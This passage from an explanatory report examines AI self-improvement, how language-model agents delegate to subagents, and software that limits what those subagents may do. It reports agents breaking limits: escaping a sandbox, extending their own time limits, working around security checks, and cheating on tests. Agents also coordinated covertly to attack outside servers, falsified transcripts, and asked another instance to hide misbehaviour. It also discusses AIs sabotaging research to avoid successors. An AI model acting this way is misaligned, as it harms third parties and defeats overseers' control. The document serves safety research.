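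The argument depends on people building AI mainly as services with bounded jobs, so it holds much better for bounded tasks than for open-ended ones. An agent with a goal that lasts for years still has a reason to improve itself, even when good development services exist. If it can't edit its own code, it could order a better version of itself from the service that develops new services, just as the catalogue agent sent its records to another company.

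A ban on self-modification would also fail to cover most of the progress Drexler describes, because it would restrict the agent but not the development process around it. Anyone worried about the pace of AI progress would need a different rule.

### Would an AI be afraid of its successor?

Omohundro expected an AI to be careful about changing itself, because a change that slightly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, from then on. The legal scholar Peter Salib extends this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People have reason to fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and Salib argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear its own successor. It might therefore refuse to build one even if it could. The argument requires only that the AI act as if it were afraid.

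Salib argues that an AI could fail to copy its goal into a successor, because an AI may not pursue the goal its builders trained it on. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paperclips and learned to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but the first AI wanted bent metal and now has a stronger rival for the supply of metal.

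Salib cites an experiment that produced this kind of mismatch. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, in a simulated world with more chests than keys. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned to value keys, although the extra ones were useless.

The AI can't copy its real values directly, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. Modifying itself gradually wouldn't necessarily help. In a forum discussion of the paper, Salib pointed out that if the AI's goals changed along the way, the new version would want to keep the new goals.

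The economist Joshua Gans earlier reached a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which a paperclip-making AI may hold back from developing an AI specialised in gaining power because it couldn't control the new system. Salib considers the model's assumptions debatable, including that the AI can improve itself only by building such specialised systems. He instead asks in what order an AI would become able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own goals.

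| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise the risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise the risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
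| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can understand why a more capable AI with different goals would be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. If alignment were easier than improving AI, the AIs might improve quickly, but people would probably solve alignment soon as well.

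Pausing self-improvement wouldn't make AIs obedient. Salib suggests a few of them might cooperate to stop people from building better AIs, for instance by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. An AI that kept to a ban to protect itself would stop complying as soon as it could align its successor with its own goals.

Salib also accepts that some improvements carry less risk. An AI that runs on faster hardware keeps the same weights, though he thinks very high speed might still change its priorities. Exact copies would share its goals, but they would be competitors if the goal referred to the AI itself, as in "the metal that I bend". His argument applies most clearly to training a new model or retraining an old one. An agent that writes a tool or edits its scaffold keeps the same model, so its goals are at much less risk, and agents have already improved a great deal this way.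 The argument also doesn't cover tool-like systems that have no representation of their own goals. People could still use these to improve AI, which Salib calls a serious danger.

The argument only works if the AI recognises the risk, can't align its successor, and cares what happens after the successor takes over. An AI with an open-ended goal meets the last condition, because a successor with other goals could permanently spoil its plans. An agent that only has to get one car painted by five o'clock may not care. If a successor has a 97% chance of painting the car in time, a satisficer with a 95% threshold will accept it, regardless of what the successor does afterwards.

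## How do language-model agents use subagents, and does the task stay bounded?

Developers give today's language-model agents a tool for starting subagents, so the agents don't need to get around a ban to do it. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows coding agents closely, noted in March that most now support subagents. The question for these systems is whether a small job stays small after an agent divides it up.

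### One job, several agents

Suppose a library gives an agent this order: find out which of these 60 imported books are still in print, use only the publishers' public websites, contact nobody, and stop once you have checked each publisher's site. The order has a limited scope, a restriction and a stopping rule. Under the design in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which covers the Research feature of Claude, the job would go roughly like this:

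1. The orchestrator, the agent that splits a task, starts subagents and combines their results, reads the order and makes a plan. It saves the plan to memory, because the system cuts off its context (the text it can see at once) beyond 200,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. It writes a sub-task for each subagent, for example 20 books for each of three subagents.
3. Each subagent starts with its own empty context, reads its sub-task and searches the web with its own tools. All three work at the same time.
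4. Each subagent returns its findings in condensed form.
5. The orchestrator combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it changes its strategy or starts more subagents. If not, a separate agent adds the citations and the library gets its answer.

A subagent knows about the order only what the orchestrator wrote in its sub-task, so any of the library's limits can get lost there.

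| What the library ordered | What a subagent might receive | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Check these 60 books | "Research what these publishers sell" | It surveys every publisher's whole catalogue |
| Contact nobody | Nothing about contact | It fills in a publisher's enquiry form |
| Stop after checking each publisher's site | "Find out whether each book is in print" | It searches without end for a book that no site lists |

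Anthropic's orchestrator at first gave subagents short, vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's research on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the orchestrator give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Some of its early agents also kept working when they already had enough results, and some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

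In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user's restriction can easily fail to reach a subagent. According to the product's documentation, *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally can't see the conversation so far and works from a message in which Claude summarises the task. If the user wrote "contact nobody" earlier in the conversation, the subagent learns this only if Claude repeats it. Users can also put standing rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which most subagents load. Two built-in subagents, for exploring code and for planning, skip the file to save time and money, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule these two must follow. Both are read-only, which limits the harm they could do.

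The more subagents Claude starts, the more likely it is that at least one won't receive a restriction the user set. If Claude passes on the restriction 95% of the time, independently for each subagent, the chance that all of 20 subagents receive it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Claude can avoid this by starting a fork, a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, including the restriction exactly as the user worded it.

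Information can also get lost when a subagent reports back. If a subagent settles a doubtful case by filling in an enquiry form and reports only "in print", the orchestrator can't tell that it contacted anyone. Anthropic compares passing results through the orchestrator to a game of telephone, and suggests that subagents save their full work in files and return a reference to it. That would preserve the results, but the orchestrator would still have to check whether the subagent had broken any rules.

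A subagent's report could widen the task, for instance if the subagent copied in instructions from a web page. Claude Code therefore adds a header to each report stating that any instructions or approvals in the report do not carry the user's authority.

### Better results through more effort

Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Opus 4 found the answer when it divided the work among subagents, but failed when it searched alone, step by step.

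Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so delegation nearly quadruples token use. Anthropic thinks delegation works mainly because of these extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

That is awkward for a task-directed AI, which is supposed to work with limited effort. But a better model can help more than extra effort. Anthropic gained more by upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than by doubling the older model's token budget. In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suited to delegation than research, because they have fewer parts that agents can work on separately.

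The early agents were bad at judging how much effort a question deserved, and some started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic responded by writing effort rules into the prompt:

| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

A comparison may take 20 to 60 tool calls. The rule for complex research sets a minimum number of subagents but no maximum, so an orchestrator that misclassifies a simple question as complex could start far too many. The rules are in the prompt, so they also depend on the model following them.

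Anthropic also built an agent that improves the system's own tools. It tried a badly described tool dozens of times and then rewrote the description, and later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. If an orchestrator could start an agent like this during a job, the system could become more capable by the end of the job without any change to its models.

### What current products limit

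Coding agents also have limits in their software, mainly on how deeply subagents can nest and how many can run at once. These are the defaults in three products:

| Product | Layers of subagents | Subagents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3 | 20 |
| Codex (OpenAI), as of June 2026 | 1 | 6 open threads |
| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | 5 | 8 in total, 5 per agent |

Both users and the companies can change these numbers. Until 9 June 2026, a Claude Code subagent couldn't start another one. According to Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents*, an independent guide, Anthropic then allowed five levels, and its documentation now gives three.

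OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends leaving the nesting limit at one layer unless a job specifically needs more. With deeper nesting, a broad instruction to delegate can lead each layer to start further agents, making the cost hard to predict. According to the same page, Codex starts subagents only when the user explicitly asks. Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), describes a newer optional mode in which Codex may also start them when it judges that delegation would help. The limits on nesting and open threads still apply there.

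A limit on how many subagents run at once affects the pace of the work more than the amount. Claude Code doesn't limit the total number of subagents a session can start. If each one takes ten minutes and Claude replaces it as soon as it finishes, a session can stay within the limit of 20 at a time and still start 120 an hour, or 960 in eight hours. An agent could fill in 40,000 catalogue records this way without exceeding the limit. Claude Code also doesn't enforce the limit in a mode called ultracode, or check it when a finished subagent resumes work.

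Users can set a maximum number of turns for a Claude Code subagent. At the limit, the subagent stops and returns partial results, but Claude can then tell it to continue, so the limit may only pause the work. A background subagent can also leave a command running after its turn has ended. Users have firmer control when they stop a subagent themselves, because Claude can't restart it unless the user resumes it first.

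When a subagent reaches the nesting limit, Claude Code removes its tool for starting agents. But most subagents that can change files can still use the command line, which lets them run a script that calls a language model. Preventing this requires controls outside the agent.

### Models trained to start copies of themselves

A recursive agent hands parts of its task to new copies of itself. Each copy can do the same, so one job can grow into a tree of agents. Many systems already work this way, but most use a model that wasn't trained in when to delegate or how to word a sub-task. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to delegate in *Recursive Agent Optimization*.

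Their agent writes and runs short Python programs, and one function it can call starts a copy with a goal that the agent chooses. The agent can start copies one after another or many at once. Every agent in the tree uses the same model and earns a reward of

(its own success) + λ × (the share of its direct copies that succeeded)

Success is scored from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. With λ at 0.4, an agent that solves its task and starts four copies of itself, two of which succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 1.2. Gandhi and colleagues used this bonus on one of their three benchmarks and set λ to zero on the other two, where the model already delegated enough.

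They also tried a bonus based on the number of successful copies. An agent that solves its task and starts two successful copies earns 1.8, and one that starts 20 earns 9. With the share-based bonus, both would earn 1.4. The model learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary sub-tasks. The number of subagents and the time for each training step grew out of control, and the success rate collapsed after step 40 of a 50-step run. This reward had the same flaw as an order to make as many paperclips as possible, because each additional successful copy raised the score.

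With the final method, recursive agents did better than single agents on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Success, single agent | Success, recursive agent | Steps, single and recursive | Seconds, single and recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting items in a simulated game | 73% | 96% | 54 and 115 | 36 and 20 |
| Questions about long game transcripts | 0.20 (average score) | 0.32 (average score) | 7 and 62 | 13 and 175 |
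| Research questions on the web | 24% | 40% | 5 and 121 | 13 and 233 |

The gain was largest on the hardest crafting tasks, where success rose from 20% to 88% even though training had included only medium-difficulty tasks. The web research result is less certain because the test had only 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 and the single agent 12.

The step counts and times cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded, so the recursive agent took about 23 times as many steps on web questions that the single agent could also answer. It was faster only at crafting, where 84% of its copies ran in parallel, compared with 1.6% on the web questions. The reward didn't penalise extra steps or copies, so it gave the model no incentive to use fewer. Gandhi and colleagues think future tests should measure how efficiently agents use computation, as well as whether they succeed.

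The agents learned to some extent to match their nesting to the task. They nested more deeply on harder crafting tasks and almost always used a single layer of copies on the transcripts. But the limits on nesting depth and steps per agent came from the surrounding software. During training on the crafting tasks, agents could nest at most six levels deep. When the researchers raised this limit to 12 for testing, agents went deeper than six on hard tasks, so training under the limit had not taught the model to stay within it.

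### Handing over the whole job

An agent may also hand its entire task to a subagent with the same instructions, which hands it to another, and so on, so the number of agents grows while none of them does the job. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe this problem and a rule against it in *LCM*, named for Lossless Context Management, a memory system in their coding agent Volt.

To start another subagent, a Volt subagent must state which work it is handing over and which it will keep. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work directly. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each delegation must therefore be smaller than the one before, so the chain must end even without a depth limit. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

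The rule has three exceptions. It doesn't apply to the first agent, which has no parent, or to read-only agents that explore files, which can't start subagents. It also doesn't apply when an agent splits its work into independent parts that run in parallel, because the parts don't form a chain.

The argument works best for jobs made of separate pieces. If each agent has to keep at least one of the 40,000 catalogue records, the chain can have at most 40,000 levels, which is a very high limit. Work with no smallest piece could be divided forever. If each agent keeps 1% of what it receives and hands over the rest, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the job is left after 100 levels. The rule also relies on the agent's own description of what it keeps, so an agent could satisfy it by keeping only "checking the result".

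The exception for parallel work could let the number of agents grow quickly. Volt has a tool that starts one subagent for every item in a list, and those subagents can use the same tool. If each agent split its work in two, the tenth layer would have 1,024 agents. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this nesting hasn't led to endless recursion, probably because each level works on a smaller unit. In their test on questions about long documents, Volt scored 74.8 and Claude Code scored 70.3 with the same main model. The test doesn't show how much the delegation rule contributed to Volt's score.

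Training can also reward an agent for handing over its entire task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on Gandhi's method and adds a reward for dividing work well. If the whole job succeeds, each delegation earns credit based on the share of the tree's final agents (those that started no others) that came from it. The reward is meant to discourage trivial hand-overs, but an agent that gives its entire task to one copy earns full credit, because all the final agents come from that delegation. Volt would refuse the same hand-over from a subagent.

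### Limits on amount and limits on purpose

The library wants the agents to do a limited amount of work, all of it in service of the order. Most of these devices limit only how much work the agents do.

| Device | Effect on the amount of work | Effect on its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Effort rules in the prompt | Suggest how many agents and tool calls to use | None |
| Limit on nesting | Caps the length of a chain | None |
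| Limit on agents running at once | Caps the pace | None |
| Limit on turns | Caps one run, until someone resumes it | None |
| Volt's rule on handing over less | Shrinks each delegation in a chain | Keeps the subagent to part of its parent's task, if the parent describes that part accurately |
| Success criteria written in advance | None | Fix what the parent will count as success |

In the main part of Lyu and colleagues' method, a parent agent writes a short list of success criteria before a subagent starts, with weights that add up to 1. The parent can't change the list afterwards, so it can't fit the criteria to what the subagent did. The same model then scores the subagent's work against the criteria. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the subagent scores 1, 0.5 and 0, its total is 0.65.

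The criteria an untrained model wrote often didn't match real success and helped little. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones, using an outside check to determine which attempts had succeeded. The full method beat strong recursive agents by an average of 5.4 points on one set of simulated tasks and 13.1 points on another.

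These criteria come closest to giving a subagent the purpose of its work. But the training rewards criteria that predict success at the sub-task, and success may not require following the library's restriction. A parent could write "finds the publisher's page" and "reports whether the book is in print", and a subagent that did both but also filled in an enquiry form would get full marks. The criteria also can't correct a sub-task that was broader than the order.

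Volt's rule has a similar weakness. If a subagent has the task "research what these publishers sell", it can hand over half the publishers to another subagent and keep the rest. Each delegated task is then smaller than the one before, but all of them go beyond the 60 books.

The library could prevent a subagent from submitting the enquiry form by restricting its tools. Claude Code lets users list the tools that each type of subagent may use. A subagent that could only read pages from the publishers' sites couldn't submit a form, even if nobody had told it not to, but it could still read far more pages than the library needed.

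## Have present systems gone past limits set on their tasks?

A restriction on an agent's tools, like the one that would keep the library's subagents from submitting forms, works only if the agent stays within it. Developers and outside evaluators have reported several cases in which agents didn't. An early case, from 2024, involved the AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When an experiment hit its time limit, the system extended the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It could do this because the limit was in code it could edit.

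### Breaking the rules of a test

In June 2026, OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.6 Sol to METR (2026), an outside research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The model had to solve software tasks without exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. It broke this rule more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR did not publish the rate of violations or the number of runs.

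The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. A limit on how much ability a system may gain during a task would need a more reliable measurement than these figures. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

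METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. According to METR, the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change the conclusions. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the rate might differ in ordinary use.

OpenAI told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

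### A result posted in the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub.

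The two instructions conflicted, which partly excuses the model, but it also had to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and spent an hour doing so. Earlier models had stopped at that point. OpenAI observed this in one run and doesn't say how many runs it monitored.

The model had found a better way to schedule the training, so the post released an AI-made improvement to AI training that OpenAI had meant to keep internal. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during another company's evaluation. The model's job was to find such improvements, so it broke a limit only by publishing this one.

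In another case, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and said openly that it was doing so. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember better kept the model within its limits for longer. A single agent can therefore forget a restriction, and a restriction can also get lost between an orchestrator and its subagents.

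OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model started a second coding agent with a setting that waives the usual permission checks, although the job didn't need it. A ban on unrestricted subagents is meant to prevent actions like this.

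### Cooperation that nobody set up

The largest case by far was in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to use only that weakness, stay off the internet and have no contact with each other. Many broke all three limits.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code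 repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

No orchestrator had started these agents, and each had its own task, but they came to divide work among themselves. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent sent it notes. The second agent then issued hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work it could trace back to the second agent.

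Each agent's budget limited how long it could work, but not how much work went into the project. An agent running low on budget could hand its findings to one with more left. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long run. METR is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because during the period it studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

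The tasks were small. Within hours, agents on the board could work out the hidden string for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they came to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive a check that didn't exist. The tasks had a definite end, but this didn't limit the agents' effort because they were wrong about what would count as finished.

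Most of the agents whose reasoning METR examined knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, after which the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

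OpenAI attributes the cooperation partly to training. It trains its models to start a few subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool, and it believes the models extended this habit to channels nobody had provided. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

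There had been warnings since May, when agents began leaving each other notes. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. In early July OpenAI blocked the route the agents had been using and erased the board. Two days later new agents built another one by a different route, much as one would expect from the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

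Some of what the agents had set up remained after they were stopped. On 20 July, a week after the last serious activity at Hugging Face, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had found material left by the earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. The earlier agents had therefore made the later ones more capable, though they hadn't built them.

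### How far the test conditions explain it

Unusual conditions made breaches more likely. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among these 198, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents with more room to reason also took part more often.

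In a follow-up test, OpenAI ran the benchmark with the scaffold and instructions of its public coding product, Codex. The preliminary result was that the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level, which suggests that users of the public product are much less likely to see such behaviour. The result is less reassuring about internal research, where OpenAI often runs models without these safeguards and where any work on successors would probably take place. A hundredfold reduction would also still leave seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the way in that hundreds of others then used.

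Rates are also hard to interpret because an agent's chance of breaking the limit depended heavily on whether it had met others that were already doing so. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them, or less if the total was larger. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A test of isolated agents could therefore greatly underestimate the risk for a group.

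The evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents that often ran large trees of subagents. METR caught these agents making errors and couldn't rule out that they had misled the investigators, since the same model had taken part in the incident. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, though all the cases METR found involved small experiments.

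METR and OpenAI also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions to the tasks, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so most showed both. Neither account suggests that the agents sought power for its own sake.

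### Broken limits, but no successors

The cases differ in how close they come to self-improvement:

| What the system did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Used more time than its limit allowed | AI Scientist |
| Broke the rules of its task | GPT-5.6 Sol, the long-horizon model, the ExploitGym agents |
| Left its isolated environment | The long-horizon model, the ExploitGym agents |
| Started a helper with looser limits than the job needed | The long-horizon model |
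| Became more capable during the task | The ExploitGym agents |
| Changed its own weights or trained a successor | None |

The ExploitGym agents gained ability by sharing tools, findings and access to other computers. Some wrote explicitly that the goal was to raise the group's "generic capabilities". This counts as a capability gain during a task, but no agent's model changed, so a rule that locked the weights would not have covered it. METR calls the agent that took over another agent's work its "successor", but OpenAI had already launched the second agent, so the first only passed on its notes and did not create it.

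The last row of the table is weak evidence. ExploitGym rewarded agents for retrieving a string, so they had little reason to train a model, and METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol unable to automate AI research in any case. The speedrun did involve training a model, but it was very small and couldn't have replaced the agent.

Breaches can still affect later models through ordinary training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that led to the July incident. By the end of those runs, the model was more inclined to break limits, although no agent had intended this.

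## Can limits be passed on to every subagent by the software around it?

The AI Scientist could extend its own time limit because the limit was in code it could edit. A limit in a prompt is weaker, since an agent can forget it or leave it out of a subagent's instructions. Several designs from 2026 therefore keep the limits in separate software that the agent can't change and that checks actions before allowing them. Each agent has a delegation budget, a ceiling on resources or permissions that it must share with every subagent it starts. The software prevents any subagent from receiving more than its parent has.

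Computer security has long had permissions that can only narrow as one program passes them to another. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) cites Agent Contracts, a framework Qing Ye and Jing Tan published earlier that year, as one of several methods that conserve resources when language-model agents delegate. The newer designs apply the same idea to permissions, the risk of harm, and agents that rewrite themselves.

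### Two rules for sharing

Spending a token uses it up, but using a permission doesn't, so the two need different rules. The conservation rule covers anything an agent can use up:

what the children hold + what the parent keeps ≤ what the parent held before

The narrowing rule covers permissions:

a child's permissions = the parent's permissions ∩ the permissions for the child's role

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions on both lists remain.

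Suppose the library gives its orchestrator 100,000 tokens to check whether 60 imported books are still in print. The orchestrator starts three subagents, A, B and C, and A later starts a subagent of its own.

| Step | Orchestrator | A | B | C | Grandchild | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The library grants the budget | 100,000 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| The orchestrator starts A, B and C | 25,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | – | 0 |
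| A spends 6,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | – | 6,000 |
| A starts a grandchild | 25,000 | 14,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| The grandchild spends 7,000, stops and returns the rest | 25,000 | 17,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | – | 13,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. A had 24,000 tokens left when it started the grandchild, so the software would have refused a request for 25,000. If each agent had its own limit of 100,000, the five agents could use 500,000 in total, and each additional subagent would raise that total by 100,000.

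The library also ordered the agents to contact nobody. Its orchestrator therefore has permission to read publishers' websites but not to submit forms. If A asks for a grandchild that can do both, it gets one that can only read. The restriction applies to every subagent, even if the orchestrator leaves it out of the instructions.

### Copies and old versions

An agent that can copy itself or return to an earlier version can break the conservation rule if each version keeps its own record of the budget. For example, if A has spent 24,000 of its 30,000 tokens, a version saved before it spent any would still record all 30,000 as available.

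| What A does | If each version carries its own record | With one ledger outside the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Each copy has 6,000 left, so the pair can spend 12,000 | The copies divide 6,000 between them |
| Goes back to a version saved before it spent anything | It has 30,000 again, so the total can reach 54,000 | It has 6,000 left |
| Starts a new version, but crashes before stopping the old one | Both keep working, with 6,000 each | The ledger stops the old version and starts the new one in a single step |

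*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a ledger of this kind. In its example, an agent that may spend up to 100 units produces two modified versions of itself. Each version passes a check that it has no more authority than the original, but together they can spend 200 units.

Their ledger gives every version a new serial number, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's, so approvals given to the earlier one don't carry over. It never erases a payment, and it works out what a version has left by subtracting its payments from its grant. Zhu and Wang proved that for all the versions descended from one original grant,

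everything ever spent + everything the active versions still hold ≤ the original grant

When a version splits into several, it stops working as soon as the new ones start. The design therefore fits successors better than ordinary subagents, whose orchestrator keeps working beside them. The test implementation also lets only one active version hold a given permission. If the library's agent split into three, only one of them could have the permission "read publishers' websites", and the builders would have to define a separate permission for each publisher. The general theory allows several holders, as long as the ledger counts them.

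The ledger also helps with shutdown, without relying on agents to keep their subagents obedient. If a person revokes one version's authority, the ledger rejects new actions by all its descendants, including any that were offline at the time, so nobody has to find them first. But the descendants may keep running and using computing power, since the ledger blocks only actions that pass through it.

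A new version can't approve itself either, because the ledger activates it only with evidence from a party that its proposer doesn't control. This would stop a satisficer from turning itself into a maximiser without outside approval, but the ledger checks only that an approval exists, not whether the approver judged the new version correctly.

### What a subagent may do

Other designs cover the more common case in which a parent keeps working while its subagents do. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each agent four lists: the resources it may use, the kinds of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not perform. Each time an agent delegates, the first three lists can only shrink and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. For example, a library agent might be allowed to read borrowers' records and to send email, but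 not both in one session, because it could then leak the records.

Each agent also has a budget with six ceilings:

- how many layers of delegation there may be
- the total "blast radius", a measure of how much damage the actions could do
- irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- combinations of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

The blast radius works by giving each resource a score between 0 and 1. If the ceiling is 1 and the agents in a chain have already used 0.7, the next subagent inherits that 0.7 and can reach only resources that score 0.3 or less. Muruaga proved that the set of resources within reach never grows from one delegation to the next.

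But the set needn't shrink, so a subagent can have the same reach as its parent. The proof also covers only a single chain of delegations and doesn't add up what several subagents of one parent can do. If subagents A and B both inherit a used amount of 0.7 and each uses another 0.3, the total is 1.3. To prevent this, the software would have to count both against one running total, as the conservation rule requires.

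*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for running agents. The system is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. A person writes the first grant of permissions, and the software records all later grants where the agents can't change them. A parent agent lends each child agent "fuel", counted in calls to the language model. The software refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel, and unspent fuel returns to the parent when the child retires.

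L3M also refuses any request for permissions wider than the parent's. The grandchild that asked to submit forms would start without that permission under Muruaga's rule, but in L3M it wouldn't start unless A asked again for narrower permissions.

L3M makes starting subagents a permission with three levels. At the lowest level, an agent can't start any. At the middle level, it can start only subagents that end when the command that started them finishes. At the highest level, its subagents can outlast that command. Builders could therefore use the middle level to give an agent helpers for a bounded job and ensure that none keeps running afterwards. This is close to the ban on unrestricted subagents that the theorists wanted, and it doesn't require the agent to recognise what counts as a subagent.

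Similarly, an agent may write a program and add it to its own tools, but the program can use only the permissions the agent already has. It can't call a language model or run arbitrary commands, and it can start subagents only through the same check the agent must pass. The catalogue agent's plan to get around a ban on subagents by writing a script that calls a language model would therefore fail.

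Eisenach and colleagues summarise this as "Capability grows; authority does not." Builders only have to decide whether a script can reach anything new, not whether it counts as self-improvement. But this doesn't limit how skilled an agent becomes within its permissions. An agent that gets better at breaking into software needs no new permission to attack a server it can already reach.

### A budget for irreversible harm

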